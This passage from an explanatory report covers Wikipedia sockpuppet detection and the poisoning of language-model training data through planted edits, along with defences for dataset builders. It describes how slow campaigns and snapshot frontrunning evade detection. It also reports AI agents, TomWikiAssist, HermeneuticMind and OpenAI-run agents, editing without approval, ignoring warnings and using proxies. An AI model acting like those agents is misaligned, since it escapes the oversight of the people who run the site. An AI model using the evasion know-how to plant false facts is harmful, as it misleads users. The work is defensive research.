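Precision was 69%, so nearly a third of the edits the model attributed to a group were by somebody else. About a quarter of all edits had no summary, so the model had only the article title for those. Raszewski and De Kock suggest also giving the model the text of the edits, and say their program could support human investigators but not replace them. They also warn that it might expose people who have legitimate reasons for a second account, such as safety.

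The following scores are not a ranking, because the studies used different data and set different tasks.

| Study | Evidence | Known sockpuppets in the data | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solorio and colleagues | Writing on talk pages | 305 confirmed cases | F1 73% |
| Sakib and Spezzano | Activity and content | 17,000 accounts | F1 82% |
| Niverthi and colleagues | Shared pages, language and timing | 8,551 pairs of accounts | AUC 0.85 after three edits |
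| Mielinytė | Comments on talk pages | About 2,500 accounts | F1 87% |
| Raszewski and De Kock | Edit summaries and article titles | 13,549 investigations | F1 67%, AUC 0.79 |

### Why the scores look better than they are

All five studies used sockpuppet accounts that Wikipedia's editors had already caught. Suppose 100 groups are active and editors catch the 60 most careless. A program that finds 90% of those 60 would score well, but its score would not measure how well it finds the other 40. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many groups remain hidden and how they behave.

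In 31.8% of the pairs that Niverthi and colleagues tested, the evader's new account stayed active longer than the old one. The classifier recognised these pairs about as well as the rest. This is mildly encouraging, but editors eventually caught all of these accounts too.

The labels also depend partly on the evidence that the programs use. Administrators often confirm a case because two accounts edited the same pages or wrote in the same way, so these features naturally predict which cases they confirmed. A high score may mean that a program accurately reproduces administrators' decisions, including their mistakes. The accounts that researchers label as genuine may also include undiscovered sockpuppets.

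Another problem is that sockpuppets are rare. Mielinytė's best model found 84.4% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the genuine editors, in a dataset where half of the accounts were sockpuppets. If only 100 of 10,000 accounts were sockpuppets, the same model would flag about 84 of them and about 970 genuine editors. Only 8% of the flagged accounts would be sockpuppets, compared with 89% in the study. Such a model can help an investigator who already has a few suspects, but searching all of Wikipedia with it would produce mostly false alarms.

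Detecting coordination is also easier than judging whether it is deceptive. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results detecting coordination but only limited success identifying deception. Either can occur without the other, since activists can coordinate openly under their own names and one person can deceive people with a single fake account. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee faced the same difficulty with the editors accused of coordinating on articles about Israel and Palestine.

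### Suggesting whom to investigate

As of 2023, Wikipedia had not adopted any of the published classifiers, according to Mielinytė. Wikimedia's researchers considered a model that would label accounts as sockpuppets, but were leaning against it because it would probably produce false positives. They also suspected it would mostly learn to recognise abusive accounts that happened to be sockpuppets. They preferred a tool that lists the editors most similar to a given account, for a CheckUser to examine. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), which grouped edits by meaning, also recommended linking automated analysis to Wikipedia's human investigations.

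Wikimedia has since built a tool that flags suspicious accounts to CheckUsers before anyone files a report. Work began in August 2025, and developers have marked the main project as complete, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*. The tool uses signals of fraudulent or abusive behaviour that Wikimedia already collects. The public description doesn't list these signals, and the developers kept some of the tool's limitations private.

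The new tool could help with the main weakness of public investigations, which is that they begin only when an editor notices a connection. Local volunteers had almost nothing to report about the accounts that each created one Woodard article in a different language edition. It is unclear whether the tool would have connected those accounts, because Wikimedia has not published how many of the tool's suggestions lead to blocks or how many point to innocent editors.

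## Why edits spread over years are harder to detect and attribute

Investigators have the most success when a group is in a hurry, as the 4hgoat accounts were. Suppose instead that the Kelverton company spreads its edits over eight years, with three employees using a dozen accounts to make one small change to the dam's article every few months. Some evidence against the company will disappear before anyone looks for it, but other evidence will build up.

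### Evidence that disappears

CheckUser's technical data is the first evidence to be lost. The 90-day limit is the default in the tool's configuration file, *CheckUser*, by Starling, Schulz and Dreamy Jazz. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Data retention guidelines* apply the same limit to all non-public personal information its sites collect automatically. After that, the Foundation deletes, aggregates or de-identifies the information. The eight-year Kelverton campaign spans about 2,920 days, so CheckUsers can see data for at most about 3% of it at any one time. An account the company abandoned in 2023 has no data left to compare with one it opened in 2026.

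Even a promptly filed sockpuppet report can wait so long that the data from the edits that prompted it expires. In December 2025, the oldest open report was almost four months old, so its data could have expired unless a CheckUser had already examined the accounts.

The IP addresses of logged-out editors used to stay public forever. Wikimedia now keeps the addresses behind temporary accounts for only 90 days, the same as for registered users, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine if there is a need for IPs of temp users*. The discussion is about whether volunteers need them for longer to deal with older cases. Grnrchst traced an eleven-year-old edit by its IP address when investigating the Woodard network, which would be impossible under this limit.

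A slow campaign also produces no bursts of activity, such as a new account appearing days after a block. The lack of bursts may hinder detection only a little, because timing alone was a poor clue in Niverthi and colleagues' three-edit test.

The lack of an obvious incident is probably a bigger problem, because a public investigation begins only when someone notices a connection. If one Kelverton account changes a date in 2019, another rewords a sentence in 2021 and a third drops a reference in 2024, each edit looks like routine maintenance to whoever checks the article that day. An editor would have to compare versions of the article from several years apart to see that all three edits helped the company.

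Comparisons of writing style depend on the same person still using the account, but over several years the first Kelverton employee might retire and hand the password to a colleague. That account would then have two writers, and the campaign could include two accounts with no writer in common. Wikipedia also loses volunteers who might recognise an old opponent's habits. The Signpost reported that English Wikipedia averaged about 446 active administrators in November 2023, below the record low of 448 it had reported a month earlier.

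### Evidence that builds up

The public edit history doesn't expire, so a longer campaign leaves more edits to examine and gives its operators more chances to make a mistake. An employee might answer a question from the wrong account, for example. If each edit has a probability p of containing such a slip, the chance of at least one slip in n edits is:

P(at least one slip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If operators make a revealing mistake in one edit in 1,000, the chance that they have made at least one is about 10% after 100 edits and 95% after 3,000. The mistake stays in the public edit history, but someone still has to notice it.

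The same formula describes the risk that an insider will talk. If five people know about the campaign and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 64%. For one person working alone, it is 18%. The 2% figure is invented, but the comparison illustrates why an organisation may find it harder than a lone hoaxer to keep a secret for a decade. A longer campaign also accumulates more files that a leak can expose. A single leak of plans linked to the Social Design Agency covered almost three years.

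Evidence that emerges late can show who was responsible, but it may not undo much of the damage. By the time an employee talks to a journalist, dozens of monthly snapshots of Wikipedia may already contain the false sentence.

### How much each clue is worth

When investigators compare two accounts, they can express the strength of a clue as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(clue | one person runs both accounts) / P(clue | different people run them)

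Some editors leave out the space after a full stop. If one account has this habit, a second account run by the same person will almost certainly share it, while an account run by someone else has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing it. The shared habit therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favor of one person running both accounts.

The ratios for unrelated clues multiply, which means that their logarithms add up:

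log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + …

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each point of evidence multiplies the odds by ten. The missing space adds 1.7 points, and an interest in dams adds another 2 if 1 in 100 editors has it. The total of 3.7 points multiplies the odds by 5,000.

Most edits reveal little about who made them. Suppose an ordinary edit provides 0.1 points of evidence on average when investigators compare it with the known habits of a blocked editor. If that editor returns and makes 600 edits from one new account, the account provides an overwhelming 60 points. If the editor splits the same 600 edits evenly among 60 accounts, each account provides only one point.

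Long campaigns are harder to detect because they tend to involve more accounts, expired data and changes of operator. Spreading edits over time doesn't itself reduce their number, and a single account that edits for ten years could be easier to identify than one that edits for a month. If drifting habits halve each edit's value as evidence from 0.1 to 0.05 points, investigators need twice as many edits for the same level of proof.

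Related clues provide less evidence together than their number suggests, so ten edits in one argument about concrete may reveal little more than the first. But a single very unusual clue, such as starting an article about David Woodard, can be stronger evidence than hundreds of ordinary edits.

### The problem of five billion pairs

The amount of evidence needed depends on the odds before anyone examines the clues. For two accounts picked at random, these are extremely low, because there are so many possible pairs. The number of pairs among 100,000 accounts is:

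100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

Suppose a program compares every pair among 100,000 accounts, or about five billion pairs. If it wrongly links just 0.1% of the pairs run by different people, it will flag about five million innocent pairs. If the only linked accounts are 100 run by one operator, about 5,000 pairs share an operator. Even if the program finds them all, only about 1 in 1,000 of its matches will be correct.

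A random pair of accounts starts at −6 points, because the odds that one person runs both are one to a million. A match from this program adds 3 points, which still leaves the pair at −3, or odds of one to a thousand. The following table compares random pairs with pairs that investigators already had good reason to suspect, which start at odds of one to ten. It again assumes that each edit is worth 0.1 points.

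| Edits compared | Points of evidence | Chance that a random pair is linked | Chance that a suspected pair is linked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001% | 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 60 | 6 | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| 80 | 8 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

Thirty edits are enough to make a strong case that two suspected accounts are run by the same person, but they are almost useless for finding such a pair in a search of the whole site. A long campaign makes that search even harder because its earlier accounts could be any that have edited in the past decade, and ten times as many accounts means about 100 times as many pairs to compare.

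Investigators can avoid most of these false matches by comparing only accounts that have edited the same article. If 40 accounts have edited the page about the Kelverton dam, they form only 780 pairs, and a program with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly link fewer than one of them on average. But an investigator who chose the accounts for that shared page can't count it again as evidence that one person runs them.

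### Deceptive accounts that lasted for years

In October 2021, the vote to make an account called Eostrix an administrator of English Wikipedia stood at 123 to 1 in favour when the Arbitration Committee blocked the account as a sockpuppet of Icewhiz, a banned editor (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*, 2021). According to a reader's comment below the article, Icewhiz had worked on the account for two years and made 22,000 edits with it.

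That may be less material for comparing styles than it sounds. Another reader counted only about 8,500 edits to articles and said that 84% of those were automated, which left roughly 1,400 made by hand. An automated edit contains almost none of its operator's own writing, so even thousands of them may provide almost no evidence of identity.

Beeblebrox, a member of the committee, credited the discovery to one colleague who had "doggedly pursued this for quite some time". The decision to block Eostrix wasn't unanimous, and the public saw little or no evidence for it. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the accusation. Members of an outside discussion site claimed that both accounts had made the same rare mistake, writing "all be it" for "albeit". If 1 in 1,000 editors does this, the shared mistake multiplies the odds that one person ran both accounts by up to 1,000. That would be strong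 evidence against an existing suspect but far too little to find Eostrix among 100,000 accounts. One reader pointed out that Icewhiz could avoid the mistake next time if the clue were published.

Several editors wanted CheckUsers to examine every future candidate for administrator. Opponents first objected on privacy grounds, then argued that technical data wouldn't have exposed Eostrix and doesn't help without earlier evidence of sockpuppetry. A base-rate calculation mostly supports them. Comparing 20 candidates with 100,000 other accounts means checking two million pairs, and a test that wrongly links 0.1% of them would produce about 2,000 false matches, or 100 for each candidate. The opponents slightly overstate their case, though, because a sufficiently rare match could be convincing without earlier evidence.

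The account Lourdes was voted in as an administrator on English Wikipedia in 2018. In November 2023, during a dispute over Lourdes's conduct, the account's operator revealed that they were also Wifione, a former administrator whom the Arbitration Committee had banned in 2015 after a case about articles on an Indian business school. CheckUser keeps data for 90 days, so its data on the edits that led to the ban would have expired in 2015.

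According to The Signpost, Sam Blacketer, a member of the committee that rules on these cases, resigned in 2009 after the committee learned that Blacketer had used an undisclosed second account before joining it.

A long editing history can protect a deceptive account from scrutiny. *Community expectation of Checkuser*, an older discussion of when CheckUsers should act, includes a proposed standard that would have let them check a new account that vigorously defended a recently banned editor. Checking a long-term editor who did the same was "probably not appropriate" without other credible signs. This distinction is reasonable because most long-term editors are honest, but it would also protect a deceptive editor willing to spend two years building a reputation.

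Longer waiting periods would do little against edits spread over years. In the 2025 request for comment *Extended confirmed definition*, editors discussed raising the minimum account age for editing some protected pages from 30 days to 90, while keeping the 500-edit requirement. The change would have slowed a group working to an election deadline, but Eostrix would have easily met either version of the requirements.

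The Eostrix and Lourdes cases are evidence that a patient person can win the community's trust, but they don't show how often this happens. Exposing a sockpuppet also doesn't establish that any of its edits were false.

### Four findings that people often confuse

A report that a company paid sockpuppets to poison AI with false text makes four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence that would support it | What can look the same |
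| --- | --- | --- |
| The text is wrong | Reliable sources that contradict it | A genuine disagreement between sources |
| The accounts are linked | A technical match, several uncommon habits or a confession | Colleagues, relatives or a brigade |
| A sponsor paid | A contract, a payment record, a disclosure or a witness | An unpaid admirer, or someone impersonating an employee |
| The aim was to influence models | A plan or message that mentions models | Propaganda written for human readers |

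The first finding, that the text is wrong, is the easiest to check years later. An editor can compare the sentence about the earthquake with the original engineering reports without knowing who wrote the sentence. But an error doesn't establish that anyone lied, because a sincere editor could have relied on a bad source.

For the second finding, the hardest alternative to rule out is a group of real people who agree. Suppose two accounts both restore the earthquake sentence after other editors remove it. If only 1 in 10,000 ordinary editors would do that, the restoration is worth up to 4 points as evidence that one person runs both accounts. But the retired engineers on the company's mailing list would restore the sentence just as readily as a sockpuppet would. Against that explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so even fifty more restorations would add no points.

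Investigators need clues that a shared cause wouldn't produce, such as the same rare spelling mistake or a reply posted from the wrong account, to distinguish a sockpuppet from a brigade. They also need evidence of contact, such as messages, to distinguish a brigade from people who simply hold the same view. Both tasks are harder when edits are spread over years, because technical data expires, people delete old messages, and sincere partisans have many more opportunities to edit the same pages. Administrators can block accounts that behave like one user without determining which explanation is right, but a journalist who wants to name the person responsible has to determine it.

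Evidence of payment usually comes from outside the edit history. In 2025 the Arbitration Committee removed the administrator Tinucherian's powers for breaking the rules on undisclosed paid editing and conflicts of interest, as Smallbones and Soni reported in *Sysop Tinucherian removed and admonished by the ArbCom* (2025). Tinucherian had made an obscure declaration of a conflict of interest ten years earlier, and had referred four times to a LinkedIn page that described a current paid editing position. Despite the passage of time, this evidence was still available because Tinucherian had left it in public.

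Wikipedia's rule against revealing editors' identities limits how openly volunteers can discuss evidence about who is behind an account. The Signpost argued in 2021 that without a clear version of this rule, Wikipedia couldn't deal properly with paid editing and disinformation. It said it could still report on paid editing under a very strict rule, but less informatively. Relaxing the rule to expose sponsors, however, would put some honest editors at risk.

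The fourth finding requires evidence of motive, and edits alone provide very little. Someone who edits an obscure article might be trying to influence a model, or might just care about the subject. A written plan to influence a model by editing Wikipedia would be much stronger evidence.

Uncertainty about each finding also accumulates. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that the Kelverton sentence is false. If it is, they are 90% sure that the accounts are linked. They then put the chance that the company paid at 50%, and the chance that it was thinking about language models at 10%. The probability that all four claims are true is:

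0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 4%

The sentence almost certainly needs correcting, yet a headline about a paid campaign to poison AI would probably be wrong.

### When a language model writes the edits

Writing style is one of the few clues still available years later, but it is weaker evidence that one person runs several accounts when a language model writes the text. Two strangers who use the same chatbot may produce similar sentences, while one person's accounts may contain little of that person's own writing. A model would probably also correct "all be it" to "albeit", removing the sort of mistake that people noticed in the Eostrix case.

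English Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule on AI-generated text on March 20, 2026. The rule prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language if they know that language well enough to check the result.

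The rule gives volunteers a reason to remove generated text without first working out who posted it. But it also cautions against acting on writing style alone, Quartz reported, because some people naturally write like a model. The exceptions add to the difficulty, because an honest editor who uses a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph may sound like someone who used it to write the whole thing.

AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions on their own, make it harder to say who made an edit. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude, and an editor blocked it.

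Later, the account posted what it said was its operator's full name. Editors had no easy way to know whether the name was correct, and repeating it could have broken the rule against revealing identities. Even with a public confession and a named operator, outsiders couldn't clearly separate the person's decisions from the program's. After the block, a blog post appeared in which the agent complained about its treatment. Gizmodo reported that the operator later said he "might have suggested" writing about the experience.

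TomWikiAssist had also edited at a human pace. Wikipedia's older bot rules were largely a response to programs that make huge numbers of edits quickly, so an agent that makes a few a day is much less conspicuous. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored their warnings. According to The Wikipedian, this account used residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Such proxies weaken technical evidence, much as generated text weakens evidence from style. Volunteers caught both accounts within weeks, but neither was very sophisticated.

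The Wikimedia Foundation had trouble attributing agents' activity even when it knew what to look for. After reports that OpenAI's agents had misused other websites, it searched its own sites for similar behaviour and published the results on October 5, 2026. It found edits by agents that it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that none of the edits was on a page visible to general readers and that almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are set aside for practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other sites. Nobody had sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

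These edits are not evidence of an attempt to plant false facts, and the Foundation found no sign that the agents had used its systems to coordinate. It did warn that agents might "make misleading edits at scale", as Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation*. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the concern of Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". A volunteer who comes across one plausible edit about a dam lacks the Foundation's advantages: its own security team, access to non-public data, and a particular company in mind from the start.

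## What dataset builders and model developers can check and repair

A developer can keep a false sentence out of a training corpus without knowing who wrote it or why. It can check how long the sentence has been on the page, whether other sources agree with it, and what happened to the account that added it. Filtering on any of these checks also removes some true text.

### Snapshots that are harder to time

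Frontrunning depends on the servers copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying them in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't tell whether the Kelverton article's turn would come at breakfast or at midnight. They put the average time volunteers take to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours and estimated the share of articles this would protect:

Share protected = 1 − (time to detect vandalism / time to copy the edition) = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

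English Wikipedia already took nearly a day to copy, so changing the order would have added little time. An edition that takes three hours to copy would get only 17% protection by the same formula, unless Wikimedia slowed the copying.

The 90% figure is calculated, not measured from real attacks. Protecting 90% of articles would still leave 10% exposed, more than the 6.5% that the researchers estimated for frontrunning without any defence. Comparing the two figures can't show how much random order would help, because the 6.5% was a deliberately low estimate and the 90% comes from an average. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't use extra accounts to put the text back after the first revert, but the 4hgoat accounts did this.

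The researchers also proposed a holding period, in which Wikimedia would copy each article, wait, and apply any reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. If the servers copied the Kelverton article at 2:40 pm and a trusted editor removed the earthquake sentence at 3:00, the published version would leave it out. Only trusted editors' changes would count, because otherwise an attacker could use the wait to delete true text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the holding period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits reverted from 50% to 90%.

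Those percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted. Suppose volunteers would eventually revert 70 of 100 false sentences and never notice the other 30. A one-day hold would remove 63 and leave 37.

Security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand recommended both defences in *AI Data Security* (2025), but acknowledged that both rely on trusted curators who can recognise a malicious edit. They also told developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, so nobody could verify a snapshot by reading it all. Wikimedia doesn't appear to have adopted random order or a holding period.

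### A minimum age for text

A developer could also admit only text that has been in an article for at least 30 days. An edit that lasts L days would then be old enough on only L − 30 of them, so its chance of being in a snapshot picked at random from one year would fall to:

P(included) ≈ (L − 30) / 365, or zero if L is 30 or less

| Time live | Chance without the rule | Chance with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
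| 1 day | 0.3% | 0 |
| 17 days | 4.7% | 0 |
| 60 days | 16% | 8% |
| 6 months | 50% | 42% |
| 1 year | Almost 100% | 92% |

The rule would have excluded 4hgoat's 17-day rewrite of Amish Shah's article from every snapshot. The promotional text in AGRA's article would have passed after a month, and the changes to that article stood for at least four years. In the earlier example of 1,000 hoaxes, the rule would prevent all five snapshot appearances by the short-lived hoaxes but less than one of the ten by hoaxes that last a year.

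A program that checks the age of words would miss a deletion, because a deletion adds no new words. To catch deletions, the developer would have to use the most recent version of each passage that stood for 30 days. That would have restored the description of Shah as a "moderate Democrat", but it would also delay corrections. If the earthquake sentence had been in the Kelverton article for eight years and an engineer replaced it yesterday, a developer following this stricter rule would still use the earthquake sentence.

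The 30-day rule also discards a month of true news, such as deaths and election results. A 30-day hold would be just as good at excluding text that volunteers later revert and would keep the recent material, but the developer would have to wait a month for the snapshot. Neither approach works well against long-running campaigns. Excluding the changes to AGRA's article would require a minimum age of over four years, which would remove nearly everything added to Wikipedia since 2022.

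### Labels, hashes and earlier versions

A provenance label records where training text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest using such labels to flag pages where people can post without logging in, or to give those pages less weight. That rule would flag almost all of Wikipedia. A more useful label would record the article, the revision and the account that added each passage. The developer could then check a year later whether volunteers had reverted the text.

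Some dataset builders already publish cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. The publishers of six image datasets began including them after Carlini and colleagues reported a different weakness, in which someone buys an expired web address and replaces the pictures there. Hashes protect against that, but they wouldn't help with the earthquake sentence, because a snapshot that contained it from the start would have a valid hash.

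Strict hash checks can also reject harmless data. One of the image datasets originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Rejecting the other 1.8 million would have discarded many images that had only been resized or saved in another format.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. Wikipedia's dated snapshots are well suited to this. A developer comparing the September, October and November snapshots of Shah's article would probably find the slanted passages only in October's. Comparing snapshots can also reveal deleted text, because those from before the AGRA edits still contain the section on evaluations and critiques. But honest editors remove sections every day, so the developer would have to either have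 a person review the flagged changes or accept a program's mistakes.

### Agreement between languages and sources

For web pages that have no trusted curator, Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The same idea could apply to facts. If a false claim has a 5% chance of entering any one source, its chance of entering three independent sources is:

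0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

If two of the sources copied the third, the chance is still 5%.

Comparing Wikipedia's language editions would have exposed the Croatian article's false description of Jasenovac, because the English, German, French and Spanish articles all contradicted it. The group that controlled Croatian Wikipedia had no power over those four editions.

The same check would have failed badly for David Woodard, whose promoters worked across hundreds of editions. A program that counted editions would have treated him as the best-confirmed subject in the encyclopedia. Grnrchst called the campaign "the single largest self-promotion operation in Wikipedia's history", according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Volunteer Uncovers Decade-Long Campaign That Created 335 Articles About One Composer* (2025). Some of the agreement between editions was genuine, which makes the problem harder to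 fix. The Signpost reported that editors on German Wikipedia had written an article in August 2010 after noticing Woodard's writings about the Paraguayan colony and an exhibition in Zurich. The network's later articles could repeat true details from that article alongside the promotion.

Requiring agreement between language editions would hurt small languages most. If the only article about a village is in Tumbuka, requiring a second language would remove it. A majority of editions can also be wrong about a local matter that one edition's volunteers know well. On an obscure subject such as the Kelverton dam, there may be too few independent sources to outnumber the false ones.

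The security agencies also recommend combining several models that check each other's answers, because planted text may affect only some of them. This would work less well for text planted in Wikipedia, since models from different companies may have trained on the same snapshot of the site.

### Removing text by blocked accounts

A developer could also use Wikipedia's own findings about who broke the rules, by taking the public list of blocked accounts and removing any of their text that is still in the articles. This requires word-level authorship records, such as those from WikiWho, a research tool that traces each word in an article to the revision that first added it. If one editor deletes a sentence and another restores it, WikiWho still attributes it to the original writer, so a second sockpuppet can't hide the first one's work by restoring it.

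This approach can catch text that has survived for years, but only if somebody has identified the accounts. Administrators blocked the last of the accounts linked to Portland's alleged contractor after Olmo 3's snapshot but before the model's release in 2025. A filter using the 2025 block list could therefore have removed text that looked legitimate at the time of the snapshot. To restore the research on AGRA, the developers would also have had to put back words that the accounts had deleted.

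Wikipedia's volunteers don't reliably do this work. They left the AGRA edits in place for more than a year after the last block. In *Damage Done* (October 2026), the Anti-Defamation League argued more broadly that banned editors' work remains unreviewed. The League has campaigned against Wikipedia's coverage of Israel, so its view of which text is biased is contested, but the AGRA case is an independent example of the same problem.

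The main drawback of filtering out text by blocked accounts is that it also removes true text. Swmmng, one of the accounts that promoted Woodard, also wrote useful articles about Czech artists. Administrators also block people for insults and edit warring, which have little to do with accuracy. If a filter removes 10,000 sentences and 500 of them are false, the developer loses 19 true sentences for every false one removed. Limiting the filter to accounts blocked for sockpuppetry or undisclosed paid editing would probably improve that ratio, although nobody appears to have measured it.

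On Croatian Wikipedia, administrators blocked people who objected to the site's far-right slant, so a filter based on the block list would have removed the critics' text and kept the administrators'.

### The signals that Wikimedia Enterprise supplies

Developers can use the "credibility signals" that Wikimedia Enterprise includes with each article it supplies, rather than build every check themselves. These signals mostly describe the latest revision, the account that made it and the state of the page.

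| Signal | What it measures | Weakness against a patient editor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revert risk | A model's estimate of how likely editors are to revert the revision | Plausible edits can score well |
| Editor's record | Account age, number of edits and special rights | Years of harmless edits improve it |
| Page protection | Who may edit the article, and until when | An obscure article rarely needs protection |
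| Reference need | How much of the text lacks citations it should have | A citation to a hard-to-find journal improves the score |
| Reference risk | How unreliable the page's sources are overall | One bad source can disappear among many good ones |
| Breaking news | A sudden burst of editing on a current event | A slow campaign causes no burst |

Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that developers can use the revert-risk score to decide whether to take the latest revision or wait for the next one. But the score can also be high for ordinary edits. In Wikimedia Enterprise's sample data, an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics had a 72% risk of being reverted. The editor had made 1,632 edits since 2022, and the edit summary described an attempt to simplify one cell of a table. A developer who rejected every high-scoring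 revision might lose a lot of routine maintenance.

The two reference scores come from separate models. Reference risk uses evidence such as how long links to a website tend to stay on Wikipedia, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models*. The model probably has little evidence of this kind for a printed engineering journal. Average reference risk in English Wikipedia stayed below 1% from 2010 to 2020, so an unusually high score might be worth investigating. But a low score wouldn't show that the Kelverton article's footnote supports the sentence before it.

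Coverage is also uneven. When the reference scores launched in March 2025, they covered only German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*. The editions where the Woodard network found the fewest volunteers therefore had the least help from these models. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Breaking News {Content Integrity}* describes a plan to start the breaking-news signal with a 24-hour marker on new entries, which would not have covered a change to an existing article such as Shah's.

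Wikimedia presents its credibility signals as context for developers to interpret. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that they are not filters or rankings and do not determine whether content is true.

Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) listed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI among its customers in January. The announcement describes how they use Wikipedia's content in their products but doesn't mention any of them filtering training data with the signals. The best public evidence of a developer's practice is still Olmo 3's report, in which the only filter for Wikipedia text removes very short documents. Commercial laboratories publish much less about their data, so some may run stricter checks privately. For now, minimum text ages, checks across languages and removal of blocked accounts' text are proposals rather than known practice. The security agencies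 thought it impractical to prescribe precise filtering methods and called the work "a best-effort endeavor".

### Finding a false claim in a trained model

Correcting the Kelverton article won't change old snapshots, mirror sites or trained models. A company can replace a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's parameters, people can keep using the copies they downloaded. The security agencies also warn that bad data can affect any models that developers build on a compromised one.

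A developer can probe its model for known false claims with a test like the one for deleted hoaxes, adding questions from exposed sockpuppet cases. It should ask about each claim in several wordings and record how likely the model is to give each answer, because the right answer may be only slightly more likely than a false one. Probing can't find a false claim that isn't in the test, which is a serious limit when a campaign is still secret.

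A developer also can't tell from a wrong answer where the model learned it. The developer could first search the training data for the claim, then use data attribution to look for paraphrases that the search missed. If the most influential documents all come from one Wikipedia edit, that edit is a plausible cause. However, a high TrackStar score doesn't prove that the model trained on the edit, and Brazilek and colleagues tested MAGIC only on a tiny training set. Outsiders usually can't run the search or the attribution on a commercial model, because they don't have its training data or parameters.

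### Four ways to repair the answer

Retraining without the false text is the most thorough repair and the most expensive. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four nodes (servers) of Nvidia H100 chips. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens would need:

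(7 billion × 6 trillion) / (1.3 billion × 52 billion) ≈ 620 times as much

That would take almost eight months on the same equipment. No developer would retrain a model for that long just to correct the cause of one dam collapse. But developers regularly train new models, and a newer snapshot would include the correction without a separate training run. The new model could still learn the earthquake explanation from an old mirror or from text that an earlier model wrote.

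Later fine-tuning takes much less compute. Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model, but the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived similar training. Training on true statements is more reliable, but the developer has to know which claim to correct. Even then, a model may relearn a fact without being able to use it, as Tian and Rizoiu showed with their capital-city game.

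Knowledge editing skips most of this training. The developer identifies the parameters that most affect one fact and changes them, so that the model associates the Kelverton collapse with concrete instead of an earthquake. This is quick, but the model may still answer as if the earthquake had happened when a question doesn't mention the cause directly, and making many edits can damage unrelated abilities. No published test appears to cover a false claim that a model learned from Wikipedia. The capital-city game suggests that such a test should include tasks that use the fact as well as direct questions about it.

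Retrieving corrected pages gives the model better text to answer from without changing the model itself, which worked in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. Many chatbots already search the web, so this repair is the most likely to reach users soon after a volunteer fixes an article. It also makes answers depend on whatever the page contains at that moment, including vandalism from two minutes ago. A chatbot could reduce that risk by checking the revert-risk score and using an earlier revision when the latest one looks doubtful. The corrected article won't help if the chatbot answers without searching, or fetches a mirror site that still gives an earthquake as the cause.
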